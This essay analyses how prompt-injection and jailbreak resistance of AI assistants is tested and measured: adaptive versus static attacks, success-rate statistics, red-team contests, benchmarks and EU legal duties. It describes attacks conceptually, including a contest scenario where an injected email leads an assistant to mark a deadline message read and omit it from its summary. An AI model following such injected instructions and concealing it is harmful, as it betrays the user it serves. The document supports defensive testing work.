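| Static tricks | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Repeated rewriting | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

These percentages slightly understate how well the static disguises worked, because each of the six disguises applied to a request counted as a separate attempt, whereas a whole tree of prompts counted as one. But even if each static success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. A company that tested either model only with old disguises would have seen almost none of the model's weaknesses. The two adaptive methods produced 76% of the confirmed failures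 of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5.

Against Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, worked almost as often as the tree search. Slightly more than half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at its first step, when the attacker had learned little or nothing from refusals. Much of the advantage over the old tricks may therefore have come from writing a fresh, plausible prompt for each request. This is still evidence against testing with fixed lists, but it suggests that testers can find many weaknesses without a long search.

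Refusals affect the comparison between models because an empty reply can never count as harmful, and Fable 5 returned one to 44% of the prompts in the tree-search and persuasion tests. Among prompts that drew a reply, the tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacking model, which may partly explain its higher rates. Franco did not reproduce the filters and monitoring of a commercial product, which would have stopped some of the attacks. On the other hand, the judges saw only replies that an earlier automatic check had flagged, so they could not catch any harmful replies it missed.

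### Whether these tests give the attacker too much

A company may object that no real attacker has these advantages. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would never see. Their contestants could see the agent's reasoning. The search could fail hundreds of times without being blocked, although a real service might notice so many attempts. If attackers like this don't exist, a company could waste money defending against them, or reject a filter that would have stopped most real attacks.

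The objection is stronger for some products than for others. An attacker can buy access to a widely sold assistant, set up an invented mailbox and practise there in private, so the victim receives only the finished email. The attacker can't practise this way against an assistant that a bank has built for its own staff and never let outsiders use, unless it closely resembles something on the market.

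The attacks also need fewer attempts than "unlimited" suggests. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the successful searches needed a median of between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues do assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, since they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much computing it takes to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors should not count as secure in the way a good cipher does. That standard is reasonable for a cipher, but a company protecting information of little value may be content with a defence that costs more to break than the information is worth.

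A worst-case test measures the strength of the defence, while a realistic test measures the risk, which also depends on how many people will attack, what they know, how long they will persist and what they could take. The worst-case test gives the attacker every advantage so that a failed attack cannot be explained by ignorance or a small budget. But its result does not show that a filter that fails against 90% of adaptive attacks may still prevent most losses if nearly all the attackers are copying old tricks.

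However, a realistic estimate of attackers' ability can go out of date overnight. If one skilled person finds an email that works and posts it online, thousands of unskilled people can use it the next day. HackAgent's attacking model was open-weight, so an attacker no longer needs much skill to adapt. A company that relies on its attackers being weak has to reassess their ability regularly.

The argument therefore supports adaptive testing before release, but only against attackers the company can plausibly expect, and most of the disagreement is about which attackers those are. It doesn't follow that the company should spend most of its security budget on attacks. Even a thorough test that fails to break a defence doesn't prove the defence is secure.

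### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has legally required the developers of some AI models to test them adversarially. *Article 55* of the AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks.

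This duty applies directly to few companies. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. The accompanying Code of Practice's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. A firm that builds an email assistant on another company's model would not normally be one of them. The duty also concerns dangers like those listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a stolen contract would rarely qualify.

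Article 55 doesn't say that the attacks must be adaptive. The Code of Practice, which providers may follow to show that they comply, is more specific. It includes red-teaming among the expected evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that the Code also requires evaluators' efforts to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to match the capabilities of people who might misuse it, which is close to the standard of the strongest plausible attacker. A provider that only replayed old jailbreaks would probably struggle to meet this requirement, though providers may choose another route to compliance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

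For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers where discussions are not enough, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

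The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the testing duty in Article 55 or the starting date of that duty.

The same regulation introduced a ban that affects many more companies. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put on the EU market an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatably produce such material. Under the regulation's introductory text, the assessment of those safeguards takes account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" by people who make no significant technical changes to the system. Providers would find it hard to show that their safeguards work without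 trying to get round them, although the regulation doesn't expressly require them to attack their own products. The introductory text also says that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence for it.

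## What a passed attack test does not show

Although a successful attack proves that a product has a weakness, an attack may fail just because the tester ran out of time, skill or ideas.

A reported success still needs checking. The security company Echo used three AI models to search open-source software for flaws and got 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only 121 potential issues remained after Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach. Once someone has reproduced an attack, however, failed attempts do not disprove it, however many there are.

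How much a passed attack test should reassure a company depends on how likely the testers were to find an existing weakness. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its new assistant has a serious weakness, and hires testers who would find such a weakness 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 86%, which is 0.9 × 0.7 divided by (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1). Testers who would find it 95% of the time would bring the chance down to 31%. Nobody knows this detection rate for a new product, and readers can't estimate it from a statement that says only that all the attacks failed.

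### What zero successes can rule out

If an attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that would still produce no successes at least one time in 20. This value is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and it is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

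In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no deaths or complications. They credit it to Hanley and advise using it when *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios when its Opus 5 model ran with its strongest safeguards. With no successes in 129 trials, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%, so the result is compatible with attacks succeeding in one such scenario in 43. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was more favourable than this result justifies. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks to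 lower the limit to one in 1,000.

The attackers made ten attempts at each scenario. It is safer to calculate the limit from the number of scenarios than from all 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%, because attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If nine attempts have failed, the scenario is probably a hard one, and a tenth failure adds little information.

Even the 2.3% limit applies only to further scenarios and attacks drawn the same way as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker does not choose attacks at random. If a malicious email could be worded in a million ways, and 100 of them worked every time, a tester who tried 129 wordings at random would have a 98.7% chance of finding none that work. The tester would then be right to conclude that fewer than 2.3% of the wordings are dangerous, but an attacker who found one of the 100 could use it successfully on every customer.

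Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with adaptive attackers, which makes the sample more like real attacks. The result still covers only attackers who have similar skill to those in the test and give up after a similar number of tries. Outsiders can keep searching for as long as a product is on sale, and a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 became known after its launch.

### One attacker against a large testing team

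A company might not be able to make up for this by testing far more than any attacker could. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a numerical example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In it, a large software product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to find the bugs before Paddy does, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

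At these rates, a tester finds one bug per 1,000 hours. In a year, Paddy finds about one bug and Brian about 10,000. Brian's 10,000 are 1% of the million bugs, so there is a 1% chance that they include Paddy's.

The original paper gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian, the defender, would need 100 million hours to reach them. The error overstates how much he finds, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's argument. Anderson also says that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian would by then have found roughly one of Paddy's ten bugs.

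Anderson considered ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker, Paddy, needs 100 helpers to find a useful one, but the defender, Brian, is no more likely to know about it. A single change can sometimes remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough that they could find all its bugs, though Anderson doubted that software sellers would accept the inconvenience to developers.

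AI allows both sides to search more. Suppose that it multiplies Paddy's hours and Brian's hours by the same factor *k*. Paddy then finds about *k* bugs a year, and Brian misses each of them with probability e<sup>−*k*/100</sup>. Paddy ends the year with about *k* × e<sup>−*k*/100</sup> bugs that Brian has not found:

| Increase in both sides' hours (*k*) | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs unknown to Brian |
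|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, but it helps the defender once Brian has found nearly all the bugs. Nobody knows which stage real products are at. The calculation also assumes that updates add no new bugs and that developers fix whatever Brian finds, though Anderson joked that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would start discarding them.

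The maintainers of Linux now have a similar problem. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, says it received two or three reports a week about two years ago and five to ten a day in early 2026, most of them correct. He says the list had to bring in more maintainers to help (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How often searchers find the same flaw

In Anderson's example, every bug is equally hard to find. If some are easier, both searchers will tend to find those. Suppose that 10,000 of the million bugs each turn up once in 10 million hours on average, instead of once in a billion. About half of the bugs Paddy finds will then be easy ones, and Brian has a 63% chance of knowing each of those. Brian's chance of knowing a bug that Paddy finds rises from 1% to about 32%.

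*Independent Discovery*, guidance from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, collects several estimates of how often different people find the same real bug. Finifter and colleagues found that more than one party had discovered 15 (2.25%) of a set of 668 Chrome vulnerabilities. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a rate of 12.7% for its whole dataset, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

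These studies count duplicates among disclosed bugs, so they leave out any that attackers kept secret. Ablon and Bogart studied a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities, which is closer to Paddy's situation. They estimated that other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of them after a year. That is several times Anderson's 1%, but an attacker holding one of these bugs could still expect it to stay undisclosed for a long time.

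Testing can help even when it misses most bugs, because it lets defenders fix the ones that are easiest to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery rates to estimate how hard it was to find vulnerabilities in Chromium and Firefox. It concluded that finding and fixing them had made attackers' searches harder.

AI may be increasing the overlap. Tarreau says the kernel list now gets duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba get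 reported more than once. Another contributor to that discussion, who had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, had seen little evidence of duplicates.

Different tools' findings overlap much less. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code and the same instructions for searching it. Of the 121 potential issues, 1 was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and the other 100 were each found by only one. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since the same model can find different bugs on different runs.

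*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of test programs and checks for crashes, while an AI agent reads new code. Over six months, the agent found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at roughly 60%. Groß thinks the six-month comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, but recommends using both tools whichever figure is right.

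A company that searches with the same popular model as most attackers therefore has a fair chance of finding what they find, but it is closer to Brian's position when an attacker uses an unusual tool. Running several different tools should help more than running one for longer.

### More successful attacks and a weaker defence

All these rates concern bugs in ordinary software. For AI models, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that it can be a mistake to retrain a model on attacks from whichever tool succeeds most often.

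Researchers ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that writes prompt injections. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies against three attacks not used in the retraining. The most successful of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

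Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. If the two results were independent samples, the gap would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

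He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but outside the main result the gaps were only one or two tasks. The experiment shows that a higher attack success rate does not guarantee a better defence, but it is much weaker evidence that a higher rate makes the defence worse.

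The probable reason is that the tools kept reusing the same techniques. Once an attacking model finds one that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by using that technique on task after task. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they do so by comparing the wording of attacks. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that its attacking model could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

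To measure this repetition, He and colleagues had a language model sort each tool's successful injections into techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for attacks from a separate source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 of 250 training steps. The researchers have not checked the scores against human judgement and do not claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

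Their own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It broke 70.54% of the practice tasks, and retraining in the same way on the injections it collected reduced the worst result on the 40 test tasks to 20.0%. That suggests variety helps, although PIPETTE also collected more injections than either of the other tools.

One adaptive search also failed on all 40 tasks against a version of Llama trained with the complete PIPETTE method, which includes a new way of retraining. By itself, that result is consistent with a true attack success rate of about 7%. A different adaptive search, with almost the same number of attempts, succeeded on one of the same 40 tasks.

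### Benchmarks that nearly every model passes

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. It is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

The security company Gray Swan developed the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART, with the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of people had refined attacks against the models available at the time, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. Claude models scored near the maximum for several releases. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it would stop using ART as its main prompt injection benchmark, and by the release of Opus 5 it had stopped reporting ART results.

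Models with similar ART scores could perform very differently under other attacks. Sonnet 5 and the older Opus 4.8 did about equally well on ART. But in Anthropic's adaptive test with 40 coding scenarios, at least one attack succeeded in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 7 against Sonnet 5. ART did not cover coding, which may explain part of the difference. In a week-long contest with 11 new scenarios, people found successful attacks on both models, though only 0.19% of attempts against each model worked.

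A newer benchmark from Gray Swan and its partners, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, separates the models again. Anthropic now reports that the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts is 2.0% for Opus 5, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But this benchmark is another fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, so it will probably become saturated too.

A saturated benchmark is still useful as a check for new faults. If an updated assistant fails a test that every recent model passes, its developer has probably broken something.

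### What a test report should state

A good report starts by describing what the testers knew about the defences, which parts of the product they could reach, and which safeguards were switched on. Without these details, readers can make unfair comparisons. In the newer Gray Swan benchmark, for example, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested its competitors' models through public services that may have had some.

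The effort behind an attack test includes the testers' skill, the hours they worked and any AI models they used. He et al. disclose that a model with 4 billion parameters wrote their adaptive attacks, and that the attacks might have broken more tasks with a larger budget. Their low attack success rates therefore don't show how often attackers with much stronger models would succeed.

A report should give the number of scenarios and the number of attempts per scenario separately, because the 3/*n* limit depends mainly on the number of scenarios. It should count distinct techniques as well as individual attacks. In light of PIPETTE, "thousands of attacks blocked" could mean thousands of versions of the same few tricks.

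The stopping rule is the testers' reason for stopping, such as reaching their first success, using up a fixed budget, or no longer finding anything new. It should also cover earlier rounds of testing. Suppose that attacks would succeed in 2.3% of scenarios, and that a company repeats a 129-scenario test with fresh scenarios, fixing nothing between rounds, until no attack succeeds. Each round has a 5% chance of being clean, so the company is more likely than not to get a clean result it can publish within 14 rounds.

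A passed attack test also does not show that the product still works. A product can resist malicious emails by stopping whenever an email looks suspicious. In the PIPETTE experiments, one of the retrained Llama models completed 15% of its ordinary tasks, down from 40% before retraining.

The seller of an email assistant could truthfully advertise "no successful attacks in 15,000 attempts". In a fuller account of the same test, the seller might explain that four testers who knew how the safeguards worked spent three weeks on the release version. They used 12 distinct techniques, made 50 attempts at each of 300 scenarios, and stopped when their time ran out. This was the first round of testing, and the assistant completed 92% of its ordinary tasks with the same settings. A buyer could work out from this account that testers like these might still succeed in up to 1% of similar scenarios.

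## Why one success among many attempts can be enough

An attacker who fails can often try again, so even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds may be large. Security specialists express this problem as a rule, the single-success asymmetry, under which a defender must stop every attempt because an attacker needs only one success.

By definition, an attacker who makes *k* attempts at a goal reaches it if at least one succeeds, so the defender prevents this only if all *k* fail. Whether each side can recover from a failure depends on whether failed attempts get the attacker caught and whether the company can repair the damage, although people usually take the rule to mean that the attacker can recover and the defender can't. Tests of AI products now provide some evidence on a separate question, which is how fast the attacker's chances grow with *k*.

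### The saying and the formula behind it

On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. When it claimed responsibility, the IRA said it had been unlucky that day, but that "we only have to be lucky once", whereas Thatcher would always have to be lucky.

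The IRA threatened many attempts on one person's life. In computer security, the same idea often applies to the many places an attacker could choose to attack. Anderson's 2001 paper on Paddy and Brian compares defending a large information system to defending the Wild West, where lawmen have to protect every place that outlaws could strike.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, expresses this comparison as a formula in *Core Collapse* (2026). It argues that the attacker's advantage comes from the structure of the problem and would remain even if the defender had good tools and staff.

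In the Alliance's model, a path is a route to the attacker's goal, and a layer is a defence somewhere along it. Let *b* be the chance of getting past a particular layer. The attacker has to get past every layer on a path, so the chance of getting through the path is the product of its *b* values. The attacker fails overall only if every path fails:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏<sub>paths</sub> (1 − ∏<sub>layers</sub> *b*)

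Adding layers of defence makes each attack less likely to succeed. A malicious email, for example, might have to get past a filter, fool the model and then escape a check on the mail tool. If each layer stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, only 0.1% get past all three. But an attacker who can try 100 independent paths like this one has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) that at least one works.

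Attackers can also choose the easiest path. In one of the Alliance's examples, a company keeps its data in a well-protected database. The Alliance puts the chance of a successful direct attack on the database at about one in a billion, though its own inputs multiply to one in ten billion. Sending a deceptive email to a developer and stealing the passwords stored on their computer has a 0.045% chance of success. Spending more on protecting the database would therefore hardly reduce the company's risk.

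The chance of a breach depends on how the paths are related, and the figure of 9.5% assumes that they are independent. If all 100 paths depend on the same login system, so that they all work or all fail together, the chance is 0.1%, the same as for a single path. If no two paths can work at the same time, it is 10%.

The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that real paths share defences and that nobody can measure the model's variables. It compares the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy from inputs that are mostly guesses. The model is a good reason to remove paths and add layers, but it doesn't establish how large the attacker's advantage is, or that every defender is at a serious disadvantage.

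### The chance of at least one success

Repeated attempts follow the same arithmetic as multiple paths. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a better than even chance after 69 attempts. Reducing *p* to 0.1% raises that number to 693, which takes a person a lot of time but may take a program very little. A company that wanted to keep the attacker's overall chance below 5% across 1,000 attempts would need to reduce *p* to about 0.005%.

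Unless *p* is zero, the result gets closer to 100% as *k* grows. This is the mathematical basis for the belief that a persistent attacker always gets in eventually. But the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures reveal nothing about later attempts, and neither assumption holds in tests of AI agents.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the limits of the formula

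Gray Swan used attacks from its older benchmark, ART, to test Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate as 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Success rates against competitors such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

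If *p* had been 4.7% for every attempt, the formula would give a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The first figure is close to the actual result, but the second is far too high, because more than a third of the cases were still unbroken after 100 attempts.

This is probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success in one scenario and no chance in another, the average is 10%, and the formula gives a 65% chance of success within ten attempts. The true chance is 89% in the first scenario and zero in the second, or 45% on average. It is lower because extra attempts add little in the first scenario, where an earlier one has usually succeeded already, and nothing in the second.

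In general, if *p* differs between scenarios but is constant within each one, applying the formula to the average *p* can overestimate but never underestimate the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks. This is because (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is a convex function of *p*, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average *p*.

A little variation between scenarios is enough to account for the Opus 4.5 results. Suppose that each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios, and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt would be 4.7%, and the attacker would succeed in 34% of scenarios within ten attempts and 63% within 100, almost exactly as Gray Swan measured. The real scenarios probably don't divide this neatly, and many other patterns could produce the same three figures. Attacks that weren't in the benchmark might also succeed in the 37% of scenarios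 where all 100 attempts failed.

### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern. In the test, an automated attacker called Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that 0.56% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded when the model could reason before acting (its "thinking" mode). At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 13.

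The table compares the formula with the results for three models. In two rows, Anthropic's probes also inspected the tool results.

| Model and settings | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking, with probes | 0.18% | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
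| Mythos 5, thinking, with probes | 0.41% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

A success rate of 0.56% means about 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 worked. If those successes had been spread randomly across the scenarios, they would have reached about 27 of them. They occurred in 13, so Shade succeeded about 3.5 times on average in each scenario it broke.

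The results were even more lopsided in Opus 5's test on graphical interfaces, in which the model controls a computer by clicking and typing. The test covered 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The overall success rate was 0.54%, but that average doesn't describe any of the scenarios well. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios succeeded.

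The attempt-level and scenario-level rates can also move in opposite directions. With probes switched on, the share of successful attempts on Mythos 5 fell slightly, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The rise is probably due to chance, since only 30 or 40 attempts succeeded in each case. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a similar result on graphical interfaces. According to Anthropic, safeguards lowered the success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. Those safeguards would have given little protection against an attacker who kept trying.

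Which rate matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends one email to each of thousands of companies cares about the attempt-level rate. A spy who wants a particular company's contract will keep trying that company, so the scenario-level rate matters more. The company resembles a single scenario, with its own prompt, tools and files. It can't tell from an average over other people's scenarios whether its own is one of the weak ones, so it has good reason to test the product as installed.

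Results for one kind of work may not predict results for another. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt, but by the 200th it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A customer could not have calculated the other figures from the single-attempt rate alone. VentureBeat noted that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no figures for repeated attempts.

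### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan also ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each model.

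In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the assistant's final reply concealed what had happened, so after a successful attack the reply would usually have given the user no warning.

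The success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The main results exclude the other four scenarios, which were part of a trial round.) Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. Under the formula, about 30 scenarios would have been broken if the attempts had been spread evenly, compared with the actual 13, so weaknesses were again concentrated in certain scenarios.

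For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so contestants may not have kept succeeding in new scenarios at the same rate.

Attackers learn from their attempts, which violates the formula's assumptions and can make it underestimate the danger. Successes against some models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found an effective method and begun to reuse it. One contestant wrote a template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Once someone has such a template, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed than the average earlier one.

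Successful attacks also transfer between models, mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the winning attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. None of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who defeats the most resistant model can therefore often use the same attack on others.

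The contest was easier than most real attacks in that contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so contestants couldn't adjust their approach halfway through. Most of the models ran with thinking turned off. Effort varied a great deal between contestants and scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as measures of security in real use.

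### Results on the newer benchmark

Gray Swan's newer benchmark grew out of this contest. In its July 2026 version, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a 3.0% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, fairly close to the measured 2.0%. When *k* times *p* is well below 1, the attacker rarely succeeds twice in the same place, so it makes little difference whether the weaknesses are concentrated.

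The gap between the predicted and measured success rates is wider for more vulnerable models. A single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply 38% within 15 attempts if each attempt were independent, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Muse Spark was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Terra was at 30.4%. Anthropic points out that one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

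Those numbers changed within weeks, when Gray Swan used an enlarged benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks for the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, even though the new test ran with some of Anthropic's general safeguards switched on. The rate rose because the added attacks and scenarios suited the attacker better, not because the model had become weaker, so anyone quoting a success rate needs to specify the version of the test.

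Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's figures are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so two or three more would have changed them noticeably. It was most vulnerable on graphical interfaces, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other uses of tools.

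Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, performed at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Models have improved rapidly since Opus 4.5, and an attacker now needs many more attempts than in 2025, but none of the results shows an attack success rate of zero across all kinds of work.

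### One attack and many readers

An attacker can make many attempts with a single action. If they hide an instruction on a public web page, the attack is tried again every time an agent reads the page, without further work from the attacker.

Suppose that 10,000 agents read a page containing a malicious instruction that has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each one. On average it will hijack ten agents, and if the readings are independent, the chance that it hijacks at least one is 99.995%. Each user's risk is small, but the company that sells the agent can be almost certain that some of its customers will become victims, so the single-success asymmetry is a more serious problem for the company.

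However, the readings may not be independent, because the agents all run on the same model. An instruction that fails on one agent will tend to fail on the rest, and one that works may work on a large share of them. If an attacker published 100 different texts with an average success rate of 0.1%, 99 might do nothing while one hijacked 10% of the agents that read it. The expected number of victims would be the same as if every text worked 0.1% of the time, but all of them would come from one text.

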